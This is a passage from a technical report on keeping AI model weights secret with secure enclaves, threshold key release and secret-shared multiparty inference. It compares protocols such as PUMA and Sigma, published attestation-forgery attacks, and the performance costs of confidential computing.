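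Some systems accept this risk because the large error is rare when the hidden number is small compared with the ring. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) avoids the shortcut because a 2023 study showed that it doesn't meet the standard definition of security. Sigma runs between two parties with the help of a dealer and works out exactly which carries occurred. In the general case this takes three rounds, where a round is one exchange of messages that must finish before the next step can start. If the number is sure to be small enough, one round and two bits of communication are enough.

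The enclaves have to compare hidden numbers to work out a carry, and also to compute nonlinear steps such as activation functions, which treat negative numbers differently from positive ones. The sign of a 64-bit number is in its top bit, but when two shares add up to that number, the top bit depends on carries from all the bits below. Conventional protocols combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about six rounds of communication for 64 bits. The enclaves can compare thousands of numbers in the same six rounds, so a wider layer adds traffic but not waiting time.

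PUMA builds the nonlinear steps from additions, multiplications and comparisons:

- GELU, a common activation function, is almost zero below −4 and almost equal to x above 3. PUMA approximates the stretch between with two polynomials that meet at −1.95. Three comparisons give the parties hidden bits that mark the right segment. The parties compute both polynomials anyway and multiply each candidate result by its bit, so that all but one become zero. No party learns which segment the number was in.
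- Softmax first subtracts the largest score from all the others, so that every exponent is negative. PUMA then approximates exp(x) as (1 + x/32)³², which takes five squarings, and returns zero if x is below −14, where the true value is too small for 18 bits. It also computes a single reciprocal of the total and multiplies every entry by it, because divisions are expensive.
- Normalisation needs one over a square root. PUMA computes this once for the whole vector and then multiplies each entry by it.

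These approximations barely change the model's behaviour. On tests of three small language models, PUMA's scores differed from the plaintext scores by at most 0.011. The 13-billion-weight Llama 2 answered 72.99% of questions correctly in a next-word test when run with Sigma, compared with 73.14% in plaintext. Some earlier systems reduced computation by replacing the functions with cruder ones, but then had to retrain the model. When Dong and colleagues replaced the normalisation step in a trained model in this way, the model's score on a grammar test fell from 0.616 to −0.020, about the same as guessing.

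### Replacing rounds with prepared keys

Function secret sharing reduces the number of rounds by having the dealer do more in advance. The dealer splits a function g, rather than a number, into two keys. Each party applies its own key to the same public input, and the two results add up to g of that input. Neither key alone reveals the function.

This seems useless at first, because the inputs in a model are secret. Sigma gets around the problem by masking the input and building the mask into the function. Take a ring with only ten numbers, in which 5 to 9 stand for negatives. The parties want to know whether a hidden x is negative. Before they start, the dealer picks a random mask, say 6. It doesn't know x, but it can list every value that x + 6 might take, work out the answer for each, and split the answers into random bits:

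| Opened value, x + 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden value, x | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Is x negative? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First party's bits | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second party's bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each party receives only its own row of bits. If x is 7, the parties open 7 + 6 = 13, which wraps around to 3, and each looks up its bit under 3. The first finds 1 and the second finds 0. These are shares of the answer 1, which means x is negative, but neither party knows that. They exchange no messages after the opening. The dealer can also add a second mask to the answers, so that when the parties add their results together, they get a masked value ready for the next step.

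A full table for a 64-bit number would need 2⁶⁴ entries, so the dealer sends a compressed version. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes one way to generate the keys for a comparison. Each party gets a random seed and a list of corrections, one for each bit of the input and one for the end. The party then walks down a binary tree, using each bit of the opened number to choose left or right and expanding its seed at each step. The two parties' seeds remain different as long as the bits match those of a secret threshold. At the first bit that doesn't match, the correction makes the seeds identical, and everything the parties compute afterwards cancels out. The same correction leaves them with shares of 1 if the number is below the threshold, or shares of 0 if it is above. Gupta and colleagues' formula gives a key of about 935 bytes for finding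 the sign of a 64-bit number.

Sigma also looks up hidden numbers in small tables. GELU is nearly the same as max(x, 0) except between −4 and 4, so Sigma computes max(x, 0) with a comparison and looks up the difference in a 256-entry table. On GPUs, the whole GELU takes five rounds. For exponentials, Sigma splits a 16-bit number into upper and lower halves, looks up each half in a 256-entry table and multiplies the results, which avoids a table of 65,536 entries.

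Gupta and colleagues designed a separate protocol for each function. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) replaced these with one general method for any function made of polynomial segments. The parties use one key to get shares of the results of all the comparisons they need, and a second key to get shares of the coefficients for the right segment. They then evaluate the polynomial with Beaver's method. Adding the mask can push a segment past the top of the ring and split it in two. If this made the key longer, the key's length would reveal something about the mask, so FuseFSS pads all keys for the same function to the same length.

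The drawback of function secret sharing is that it needs a lot of prepared material. The parties can use each key only once, because a second opening under the same mask would reveal the difference between two hidden numbers. For one 64-token pass through a 7-billion-weight model, Ma and colleagues measured 146 gigabytes of material with Sigma and 134 gigabytes with FuseFSS.

### One layer in three enclaves

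Suppose enclaves A, B and C run the 70-billion-weight model with PUMA's protocols. The user's device splits the number of each prompt token into shares and sends two to each enclave. The enclaves compare this hidden number with every position in the vocabulary, which gives them shares of a list containing a single 1 and otherwise zeros. Multiplying the list by the table of token vectors picks out the right vector without showing any enclave which one it was. For a new token, the first layer then goes as follows:

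1. To normalise the vector, the enclaves square its 8,192 entries and add up the squares. They jointly compute one over the square root of the total, and multiply each entry by the result.
2. They compute the query, key and value, and each enclave stores its shares of the key and value for later tokens.
3. They multiply the query by all the stored keys to get the scores. Both factors are hidden here, as in a product with a weight matrix, so the same protocol works.
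4. They run softmax on the scores. Finding the largest score takes a knockout tournament of comparisons, so longer texts need more rounds.
5. They complete the attention step with two more products and an addition. The addition needs no messages.
6. They normalise again and run the feed-forward step with the same protocols, applying the activation function to each entry between the two matrix products.

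Each enclave ends with two shares of the new vector. The next layer takes its input in this form, so the enclaves can run any number of layers in a row. They rescale after each multiplication.

Throughout the computation, enclave A's shares and the messages it receives look like random numbers. Enclave A has access to the architecture and the number of tokens, but not to the weights, the prompt, the attention scores or the outcome of any comparison. These guarantees hold against one semi-honest party, meaning one that follows the protocol but tries to infer secrets from the data it receives.

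Because the outcome of a comparison is hidden from the enclaves, they can't use it to skip work. This is a problem for mixture-of-experts models, which reduce computation by sending each token through only a few of the many blocks in a layer. Revealing which blocks a token used would leak information about it, but running every block would lose that benefit. Das and colleagues list two systems, CryptoMoE and SecMoE, that target such models.

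After the last layer, the enclaves hold shares of a score for every token in the vocabulary. PUMA's servers send their shares of the result to the user, whose device adds them up. An owner worried about distillation might prefer the enclaves to choose the token jointly and reveal only that token, because the full list of scores is more useful for training a copycat model.

### What the dealer knows

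Sigma and FuseFSS need a dealer to send out random numbers and keys, while PUMA does not. With three vendors, enclaves from A and B could run the model and C's enclave could be the dealer. C's enclave would receive neither weights nor prompts, so an attacker who could read only its memory would learn nothing about either.

But the dealer knows all the masks, so if it colludes with one computing enclave, it can recover the entire model, along with every prompt and answer whose masks it still has. In the Beaver example, both computing enclaves learned that w − a = 4 and x − b = 1. If either passed these numbers to the dealer, the dealer could add a = 3 and b = 4 to recover w = 7 and x = 5. It could recover a whole matrix W the same way, since W = D + M.

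Deleting old masks protects past prompts but not the weights. The dealer can delete b after one use, but it has to keep M, or a seed that regenerates it, to prepare c for the next token. The seed works much like a weight key, because an attacker who has it can recover all the weights from the copy of D in either computing enclave. It may be only 32 bytes long. The dealer's enclave therefore needs as much protection as the other two, even though it never handles the model. An attacker has to break two of the three enclaves, as with replicated sharing.

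The dealer also has more to do than a keyholder, because it must supply new random numbers and keys for every token, while a keyholder can sit idle between starts. Gupta and colleagues note that two parties can generate this material themselves with other protocols, which generally means more computation and traffic. Otak, one of the designs between the two main ones, distributes the dealer's job.

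### Which systems keep the weights split?

Most research on "private inference" addresses a different problem, in which a customer wants to use a company's model without revealing the prompt. The company wants to keep the weights from the customer, but its own server can hold them in plaintext. Das and colleagues found that 49 of the 62 systems they reviewed protect both the input and the model. However, they define model privacy as hiding the weights from the customer, so a system can qualify even if one server holds the whole model.

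For an owner who doesn't trust any single machine, what matters is whether any party to the computation has the plaintext weights. Five prominent systems compare as follows:

| System | Who computes | Where the weights are | Do they stay split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | Three servers | In shares on all three | Yes |
| Sigma | The model provider and the client, with a dealer | In plaintext at the provider | No, but the method allows it |
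| FuseFSS | Two servers, with a dealer | Public by default | Only if combined with secret-shared matrix products |
| BumbleBee | A server and a client | In plaintext at the server | No |
| NEXUS | A server, on the client's encrypted input | In plaintext at the server | No |

In PUMA, no party holds the whole model as long as the owner stays out of the computation. An earlier version of the paper, *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023), also allows the owner to act as one of the three parties. That party would then have the whole model in plaintext, and anyone who broke into it could take the weights without breaking into the other two.

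With a fairly small change, Sigma could run a model without any enclave holding its weights. The provider now knows the weights and their masks, and sends the masked weights to the client. The owner could instead send the masked weights to two enclaves and take no further part, leaving only the dealer with the masks. The enclaves could then run the same computation, because Sigma already multiplies matrices with both factors masked. FuseFSS covers only the nonlinear steps and rescaling. Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public unless stated otherwise, but note that their method also works with secret-shared matrix products.

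BumbleBee and NEXUS would be harder to adapt. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025) lists BumbleBee among systems that run between a client and a server, and Das and colleagues say it combines homomorphic encryption with MPC. NEXUS uses only homomorphic encryption, so the server can process the encrypted prompt without exchanging messages with the client. Both benefit from having the weights in plaintext on the server, because multiplying an encrypted number by a known one takes much less computation than multiplying two encrypted numbers. Das and colleagues also point out that weight multiplications generally take more work when the weights are in shares. A model whose weights must stay split may therefore run more slowly than the speeds reported for systems with plaintext weights.

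## What does an attacker gain by breaking one enclave in each design?

In threshold release, an attacker who breaks the inference enclave gets the whole model, while one who breaks a keyholder gets a single key share, which is useless alone. In secret-shared inference, no single enclave yields the whole model, but an attacker who takes control of one can read its shares and tamper with the computation.

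The table assumes either a two-of-three key split with the model running on vendor A's hardware, or enclaves from A, B and C running the model on replicated shares.

| What the attacker does | Threshold release | Secret-shared inference |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks one keyholder | Gets one share, which gives no information about the weight key | Does not apply |
| Reads the inference enclave's memory | Gets all the weights, plus current prompts and answers | Does not apply |
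| Extracts vendor A's attestation key | Gets enough key shares to decrypt the whole model | Can pose as A's enclave and get its shares, which are useless alone |
| Reads one MPC enclave's memory | Does not apply | Gets shares that are useless alone |
| Makes one MPC enclave deviate from the protocol | Does not apply | Causes wrong answers and may learn some weights; with malicious security, can only stop the computation |
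| Breaks two vendors | Gets the whole model | Gets the whole model |
| Exploits a serious bug in software that every enclave runs | Gets the whole model | Gets the whole model |

An attacker who controls only the machine around an enclave gains much less. Xu and colleagues assume that such an attacker can delay or drop the enclave's messages but can't see inside it. If one keyholder stops responding, the other two can still release the key. The model stops if an MPC enclave does, because all three take part in every multiplication, but the weights stay secret. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), a survey, makes the same point about parties that refuse to send data.

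Splitting the key protects it when an attacker breaks one keyholder. Secret Network, a blockchain that runs programs in enclaves, did not split its master key and gave every participating node the same one. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one node's enclave and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network. With a two-of-three split, the same break would have given them only one of the two shares needed to reconstruct the key.

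### One forged report can satisfy every keyholder

The keyholders run on different hardware and can have different administrators, but they all use the same evidence to verify the inference enclave. Only vendor A can attest to an enclave on vendor A's hardware. B's and C's keyholders can't look inside that enclave, so they both check vendor A's signature.

Suppose an attacker has a key that signs valid vendor A reports. The attacker can describe an ordinary computer as the approved enclave, put the keyholders' nonces and the attacker's own public key in the report, and send it to all three keyholders. Each keyholder follows its policy correctly and sends back a share. A higher threshold doesn't help, because every keyholder would accept the same report. Threshold release protects the stored key against theft from a keyholder or misuse by one administrator, but the running model is only as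 safe as the hardware it runs on and that vendor's attestation.

Researchers demonstrated this kind of forgery twice in late 2025. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes the attacks. In WireTap, disclosed on 30 September, researchers obtained a signing key from an Intel SGX machine with older DDR4 memory in under 45 minutes. Intel's verification library accepted reports forged with the key. The researchers used a forged report to join Secret Network's test network, which then sent them its secret seed. A keyholder would likewise send its share to an attacker who presented a forged report.

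TEE.fail followed on 28 October and extended the attack to newer DDR5 memory and to TDX. The attack took about 15 minutes. The team forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it still verified at Intel's highest trust level. Keyholders that compare measurements with an approved list would reject that report, but an attacker with the signing key can copy the approved values into a forged one.

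Both attacks need physical access to a machine, but any machine whose key the verifier accepts will do, including one the attacker bought. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them that a microcode update can't fix the memory encryption in current processors.

Forging a report may also be easier than stealing weights from a running enclave. The TEE.fail device can watch only one memory channel at a time, and the team used it to recover short secrets such as keys. A loaded model's weights are in the GPU's own memory, which the device doesn't reach. An attacker with a forged report doesn't have to read the weights from memory, because the keyholders provide what is needed to decrypt the file.

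### Can the keyholders ask for better evidence?

One possible defence is to require evidence from the GPU as well as the CPU. On the servers that Asad and Grunseid tested, a remote party checks an Intel report on the virtual machine and an Nvidia report on the GPU. If an attacker had to forge both, breaking one vendor's security would no longer be enough.

However, the attacker can forge the CPU's report and borrow a genuine one for the GPU. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), Nvidia's attestation shows that a GPU is genuine and running in confidential mode, but not that it is attached to the machine requesting the key. *C8s* (2026), a design for running groups of enclaves, explains that a confidential GPU must be paired with a confidential CPU, which is the trust anchor for the pair. This is why Chuang and colleagues could present a GPU report from another computer as their own. They passed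 Nvidia's attestation while running a notebook tool and a chatbot interface with no enclave protection.

Combined evidence would be much stronger if the GPU's report identified the CPU it was attached to. Sending the key shares directly to the GPU would also help, provided the GPU did not pass the decrypted weights back to the CPU.

Keyholders can also accept only machines they already know. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organisation running the machines sign a certificate for each processor's unique identifier. A keyholder would check the attestation report, then check that the identifier in the vendor's evidence matches one of these certificates. This works even if an attacker has stolen an attestation key from a machine they bought, because the vendor's certificate ties the key to that machine's processor, which the organisation hasn't certified. The extra check took about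 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. The organisation can also remove a machine without waiting for the vendor.

This defence would have stopped an outsider with a WireTap or TEE.fail key from an unlisted machine. It doesn't stop someone who can reach a listed one, and Sakurai excludes that case. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related check that ties a virtual machine's attestation to evidence signed by the cloud provider. It argues that a provider would lose more from a ruined reputation than it could gain by attacking its own hardware. That may be true for ordinary customers' data, but the weights of a leading model are worth far more, and their owner adopted enclaves to avoid trusting the cloud operator. The Ritual essay warns that even brief physical access, perhaps through an insider, makes the attack cheap and fast. It also argues that fitting the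 device in a guarded data centre would involve several people and be hard to do without leaving traces.

An attacker doesn't always need physical access either. In the Mior attack, malicious software on a genuine AMD machine received an attestation report that described harmless software. If that machine were on the list, its identifier would match. A dishonest vendor could also certify an attacker's key under a listed machine's identifier. Known-machine lists greatly reduce the number of machines an attacker can use, but security still depends on vendor A.

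A limit on outgoing traffic can slow theft from the running enclave without blocking normal answers, because a 500-token answer is a few kilobytes and the weights are 140 gigabytes. Copying the weights would take 39 hours at one megabyte per second, or 16 days at 100 kilobytes per second. That gives the defenders time to notice, as long as the attacker doesn't control the equipment that enforces the limit.

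The same limit does not stop an attacker who forges a report and already has the encrypted file, because that attacker needs only the key shares, which total about a hundred bytes. For the limit to help, the owner would have to keep the encrypted file behind it too, and so give up the convenience of ordinary cloud storage.

Traffic limits work less well for secret-shared inference because the enclaves exchange so much data. Das and colleagues project gigabytes of traffic per token for a model with 70 billion weights. Each enclave stores about 1.1 terabytes of shares, so if each token took four gigabytes, copying those shares out would add no more traffic than 280 tokens normally do. However, one enclave's shares are useless without another's.

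### What a deviating enclave can learn

The case for secret-shared inference so far is that an attacker learns nothing by reading one enclave. But an attacker who has broken an enclave, or forged a report to take its place, can also send altered data to the other parties. PUMA's guarantees apply only if no party does this.

In the earlier example, the weight is 7 and the input is 5. Suppose the input came from a previous multiplication, so enclave A produced one of its shares and sent a copy to C. A malicious A adds 1 to both its own copy and the one it sends. The shares are still consistent, so C doesn't detect the change, but the hidden input is now 6 and the next product is 42 instead of 35. Someone who sees both results can subtract them to get the weight, 7.

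In a real model, the attacker sees only the final output, which they could get by paying for an account, for example. If the service returns the full list of scores, that output is enough to expose the last weight matrix. The attacker sends the same prompt twice and has the broken enclave add 1 to one entry of the final vector the second time. Each score then changes by one weight, so the difference between the two lists is one column of the matrix. Repeating the altered query for each of the vector's roughly 8,000 entries exposes the whole matrix. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the matrix contains about a billion weights, or 1.5% of the model.

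Earlier layers are harder to attack because softmax and the other nonlinear steps obscure the effect of a change. A service that returns only the chosen token also reveals much less per query. But neither of these proves that the weights stay secret, and a semi-honest protocol has no proof of secrecy once a party deviates from it.

### Can attested code keep the enclaves honest?

A fast semi-honest protocol might be enough, because attestation shows that each enclave is running the approved program, and that program doesn't cheat.

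Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Loricae*, found that it isn't, even if every enclave works as designed. An enclave still has to load data from storage that the operator controls, and the operator can use this to corrupt the result in two ways:

- Many protocols use correlated randomness, which can take up too much space to keep inside the enclave. The operator can give one enclave shares from the wrong set. In the Beaver example, the enclaves need shares of the same 3, 4 and 12. If one of them loads its part of a different triple, they follow the protocol correctly and get the wrong product.
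- A long computation saves its progress so that it can restart after a crash. The operator can crash the enclaves at chosen moments and then restart one from an outdated save. If the others have since repeated the step with new random numbers, their shares no longer match.

A simple authentication tag can't detect either trick, because the data is genuine but out of place. Loricae encrypts everything it stores under a key that only the same program on the same processor can recreate. It also labels each item with the session, the participating enclaves and the item's position in the computation. After a crash, the enclaves agree on a new session label, so an outdated save no longer matches.

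Li and colleagues prove that this makes a semi-honest protocol secure against a malicious operator if the hardware is at least a "filmy" enclave, where an attacker may see the program's data but can't alter the program's behaviour or read its cryptographic keys. This describes an enclave that leaks data through timing or power use. MPC is still necessary because such an enclave can't keep plaintext weights secret.

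The assumption fails in the attacks that matter most here. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can run any program and pass it off as the approved one. Li and colleagues justify the special treatment of keys partly by noting that experts audit cryptographic libraries and write them to resist side channels. Yet Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from such code, in the widely used OpenSSL library, inside an AMD enclave. Loricae therefore handles a dishonest operator and a leaking enclave, but not broken vendor attestation, which was the reason for using several vendors.

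Relying on the hardware does not always save much time either. On small tasks on a local network, Loricae was on average only 1.2 times as fast as protocols that assume an honest majority, such as two honest enclaves out of three. It was on average 71.4 times as fast as protocols that use cryptography to protect against malicious parties even when all but one are malicious. Li and colleagues tested comparisons, simple functions and a neural network, but no language models.

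### Catching a cheating enclave

Maliciously secure protocols let the honest parties detect a false value. A common method attaches a tag to each hidden number. Suppose the secret tagging key is 9, and the enclaves hold it only as shares. They also hold shares of the input, 5, and of its tag, 9 × 5 = 45. If enclave A changes the input to 6, it must also add 9 to the tag to make it 54. Enclave A doesn't know the key, and a guess has a 1% chance of being right in this small ring. Real systems make that chance negligible. The enclaves check the tags before they release an answer, and stop if a check fails.

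The attacker can then still shut the service down but can't learn weights from altered answers. The number of enclaves the attacker has to break doesn't change. If any two enclaves hold enough shares to rebuild the model, an attacker who breaks two can rebuild it without altering any answers.

In *Mosformer*, Cheng, Xia and colleagues measured the overhead of malicious security for a language model. Their three-party system tolerates one malicious party and, unlike Sigma, doesn't rely on a trusted dealer. They compared it with a semi-honest version that omits the checks. On a local network, the checks roughly quadrupled the time to process 64 tokens with GPT-2 base, a small model from 2019, from 9.7 to 39.3 seconds, not counting preparation. Traffic rose nearly sevenfold, from 0.45 to 3.07 gigabytes.

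Other systems reduce these overheads for different numbers of parties. *SHARK* (Gupta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) combines malicious security with function secret sharing, the method Sigma uses to save rounds. Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2026) call SHARK the best existing system for two parties. Their own system, *LightShark*, ran 1.49 to 2.69 times as fast and cut traffic by two thirds on a small language model.

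*SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses larger groups of parties. In earlier systems, traffic for the nonlinear steps grew with the square of the number of parties, so going from three to six would quadruple it, whereas in SMASH it only doubles. The system ran up to 18.9 times as fast as existing general-purpose frameworks, with up to 103 times less communication. This makes it more realistic to add vendors, if an owner can find enough of them.

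Das and colleagues found that most of the 62 systems they reviewed are semi-honest, meaning they assume every party follows the protocol. A company may accept that assumption about two well-known firms. But an owner who uses enclaves from several vendors is planning for one of them to fail, and a failed enclave may do anything. Secret-shared inference should therefore use malicious security by default, and overhead estimates based on semi-honest systems are too low.

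### How independent are the vendors?

This calculation shows how much the protection depends on the vendors failing separately. Its figures are illustrative, not estimates. It assumes that each vendor has a 0.1 chance per year of a break that lets an attacker both read its enclaves and forge its reports. The right-hand column adds a 0.05 chance of a shared cause that breaks all three vendors at once.

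| Arrangement | Separate breaks only | With a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One enclave from one vendor | 0.100 | 0.145 |
| Threshold release, two of three keyholders | 0.109 | 0.154 |
| Secret-shared inference, any two enclaves can rebuild the weights | 0.028 | 0.077 |
| Secret-shared inference, only all three can rebuild the weights | 0.001 | 0.051 |

For secret-shared inference with a threshold of two, the chance that exactly two vendors break is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027. Adding the 0.001 chance that all three break gives a 0.028 chance that at least two break.

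Threshold release does slightly worse than a single vendor. The attacker can succeed by breaking A, which has a chance of 0.1, or by breaking B and C but not A, which adds 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009, for a total of 0.109. Requiring all three shares would remove the extra 0.009 but couldn't bring the total below 0.1. If the owner runs copies of the model on both A's and B's hardware to serve more users, breaking either one is enough, and the chance rises to 0.19. The Ritual essay argues that every additional operator holding the same secret is another place to steal it from, unless MPC splits the secret between them.

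The 0.028 also assumes that an attacker gains nothing by breaking only one enclave. If a single deviating enclave could eventually extract the weights from a semi-honest protocol, breaking any one of the three would be enough, and the chance of theft would be 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. That is an upper limit, since extraction would take many queries and might be impossible for most layers. Still, using three vendors without malicious security could be worse than using one.

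If a single cause can break enclaves from more than one vendor, secret-shared inference with a threshold of two is 1.9 times safer than a single vendor, down from 3.6 times. Several such causes are plausible.

Sakurai traces TEE.fail and another attack, Battering RAM, to a weakness in how current enclaves encrypt memory, and says that only new hardware can fix it. TEE.fail, a physical attack, worked against both Intel and AMD, so the assumption that each type of enclave needs its own exploit fits software attacks better than physical ones.

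A government could be another. The Ritual essay argues that a secret legal order could force a processor company to hand over the signing keys for particular machines, though its author calls this speculative. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so one government could approach all three.

It's also hard to find a third CPU vendor. Arm has a comparable design, but Sakurai had to test it in an emulator because no production hardware was available in 2026. Xu and colleagues ran their system on enclaves from Intel and Hygon, a Chinese company whose chips may not suit an American owner. Amazon's Nitro is easy to rent, but according to the Ritual essay, it doesn't encrypt memory and so offers no protection against an Amazon insider with physical access.

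GPUs are the most serious shared dependency. If A, B and C all use Nvidia's GPUs, each enclave passes its shares to Nvidia hardware for the matrix products. A flaw in those GPUs, or a dishonest Nvidia, could then expose all three sets of shares, even if the CPUs come from three different companies. If the GPUs also have a 0.1 chance of being broken, and there is no other shared cause, the chance of losing the model rises from 0.028 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.028 = 0.125.

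Recent systems show little sign of an alternative to Nvidia's GPUs. C8s accepts Intel or AMD CPUs but only Nvidia GPUs, and EnclaveX and the tests by Asad and Grunseid also use Nvidia's. It is less clear whether another maker sells a comparable GPU in late 2026. An owner would need one that encrypts its link to the CPU and signs reports that outsiders can check.

Without a second supplier, the owner could run one of the enclaves on CPUs alone, but that would slow down the whole group because the others have to wait for it. The owner could also give one enclave ordinary GPUs from another maker. The operator could then see that enclave's shares and would need to break only one more enclave to get the model.

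Shared software can undo the separation just as completely. If the three MPC enclaves run the same program, an attacker who finds a way to take control of one can use the same method on the other two. Attestation won't reveal the problem, since the measurements are correct. The same applies to three keyholders that run identical software. In threshold release, a bug in the inference program is enough to expose the model.

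Independently written programs would help, and they are easier to produce for threshold release. A keyholder program only has to store a share, check reports and encrypt a reply, so three teams could each write one. An MPC program is much larger, and three versions would have to agree on every rounding step and message. Owners who use a single version should at least keep it small and have outsiders review it.

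## What does threshold release cost at start-up and per token?

Splitting the weight key among keyholders should add less than a second to each start of the model, and it adds nothing to each token. The larger overheads come from using an enclave at all, so an owner with a single key service has them too. Loading the weights takes from a few seconds to several minutes. In published tests, enclaves reduced a running model's throughput (tokens produced per second) by anywhere from about 1% to about half, and software accounts for much of that range.

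### Collecting the shares

Attestation accounts for most of the wait for the shares, and a single key service requires it too. *EnclaveX* reports an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 attestations of an Intel TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia H200 GPU. Conditions were favourable because the verifier ran on the same machine, Intel's certificates were already cached, and the software skipped some checks that it couldn't yet perform on pre-production hardware. Keyholders in other clouds would add network delay, but they can all check the same report at the same time, and with a two-of-three split the enclave only waits for the second reply.

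The cryptography takes far less time. Rebuilding a key from two Shamir shares takes a few multiplications. Keyholders that jointly unwrap the weight key instead have more to compute, but Haller and colleagues measured times in the millisecond range for three SGX enclaves on a fast local network, including the exchange of partial results.

In *RSS*, Rezabek, Glas and colleagues (2026) ran threshold signing, in which holders of key shares jointly sign a message, inside AMD and Intel confidential virtual machines. With 40 participants, signing took tens of milliseconds and generating the shared key took seconds. The enclaves added little to either time. These are high estimates for the cryptography in a key release, because signing takes more work than sending out a stored share and an owner needs only three keyholders. They leave out the attestation that must come before a release.

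NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up that adds no delay to individual requests. Some owners may want the enclave to renew its permission regularly, which OPAQUE's format allows. At 1.16 seconds per attestation, hourly renewal would take 0.03% of the hour, and the model could keep running during renewal.

Other parts of start-up take longer than collecting shares. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that assigning a group of linked B300 GPUs to one confidential virtual machine took 10 to 20 seconds.

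### Loading the weights

Suppose the owner stores the 70-billion-weight model at one byte per weight, which makes a 70-gigabyte file. Confidential mode makes the most difference when the weights are copied to the GPU. Normally, a GPU reads the CPU's memory directly, but it can't read an enclave's private memory. The CPU therefore encrypts each piece of data and puts it in a shared staging area, called a bounce buffer, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. The GPU sends data back to the CPU the same way.

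The rate depends on how the software makes the copy. Programmers usually lock a block of CPU memory in place, or "pin" it, so the GPU can read it at full speed. Verma and Drean (2026) found in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that pinned memory kept only about a fifth of its speed in confidential mode, which made it slower than ordinary memory. The table applies several measured rates to the 70-gigabyte file.

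| Copy from CPU to GPU | Measured by | Gigabytes per second | Time for 70 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300, no confidential mode | Yin and Wang | 55.5 | 1.3 seconds |
| B300, confidential, several processes at once | Yin and Wang | 34.2 | 2.0 seconds |
| B300, confidential, ordinary memory | Verma and Drean | 15.0 | 4.7 seconds |
| B300, confidential, one process | Yin and Wang | 11.3 | 6.2 seconds |
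| B200, confidential, slowest test | Asad and Grunseid | 3.5 | 20 seconds |

More CPU threads don't necessarily speed up copying. In another of their tests, Asad and Grunseid copied 10.2 gigabytes per second with one thread but only 5.4 with 16, because a single CPU core does the encryption for each GPU session. Yin and Wang got around this limit by opening several sessions with the same GPU. A model spread over several GPUs should also load faster, because each GPU has its own session.

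The enclave also has to decrypt the stored file. Asad and Grunseid measured decryption speeds of up to 13.9 gigabytes per second on one core, enough to decrypt 70 gigabytes in about five seconds, and several cores can work on different blocks at once. Actual software can be much slower. In tests of the encrypted model file format described in *CryptoTensors* (2025), opening one matrix of 156 million numbers took 0.375 seconds with encryption and 0.110 without. If each number took two bytes, the encrypted rate was about 0.8 gigabytes per second, and 70 gigabytes would take nearly a minute and a half.

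The loading program can matter more than any of these rates. Yin and Wang loaded a 63-gigabyte model onto a B300 in confidential mode. The default loader of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, took 287 seconds, and their own loader took 8.4. They call this a 34-fold slowdown, but because both runs were in confidential mode, the ratio measures the gain from tuning, not the enclave's overhead. At the same speeds, 70 gigabytes would take 317 seconds with the default loader and 9.2 with theirs. The faster time leaves out about five seconds spent opening GPU sessions beforehand, which an enclave could do while it waits for its key shares. Both loaders read an unencrypted file format, so decryption would add to these times.

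Start-up time matters little for a model that runs for weeks, since five minutes of loading is 0.05% of a week. It matters more when an owner has to add copies quickly during a surge in demand, because users wait while each new enclave loads.

Loading time also matters when several models take turns on one GPU. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) swapped three models of 7 to 8 billion weights in and out of an H100 during 20-minute tests. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 31 to 41%. Half of the requests met a 40-second deadline in confidential mode, compared with 70% without it. The researchers attributed the slowdown mainly to the encryption involved in loading models onto the GPU.

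Threshold release could make each model swap take longer. If the enclave keeps a decrypted copy of each model in CPU memory, it only has to copy the model to the GPU again. If it wipes those copies and the key, it has to request the key from the keyholders for every swap.

### Running the model

Most of the groups that have measured steady-state overhead sell confidential computing. Yin and Wang work at Phala. Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which runs models for customers inside enclaves, and Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which is in the same business. NVIDIA sells the GPUs, and two of EnclaveX's four authors are affiliated with Scontain, whose software the system uses. Some vendors still report unflattering numbers, and Tinfoil's are among the worst.

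Two of the studies come from outside the industry, or nearly so. ETH Zurich researchers wrote *Confidential LLM Inference* with some funding and hardware from Intel. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested two models for Anonym, which is part of Mozilla.

Each row below compares confidential mode with the same or equivalent hardware without it.

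| Source | GPUs | Model and load | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100 | Llama 2 7B on vLLM, various batch and prompt sizes | 4–8% lower throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral 7B at 10 requests per second | 15.0% lower throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3 30B at 5 requests per second | 17.5% lower throughput |
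| *EnclaveX* | One H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, batches of 1 to 64 | 35–74% longer between tokens |
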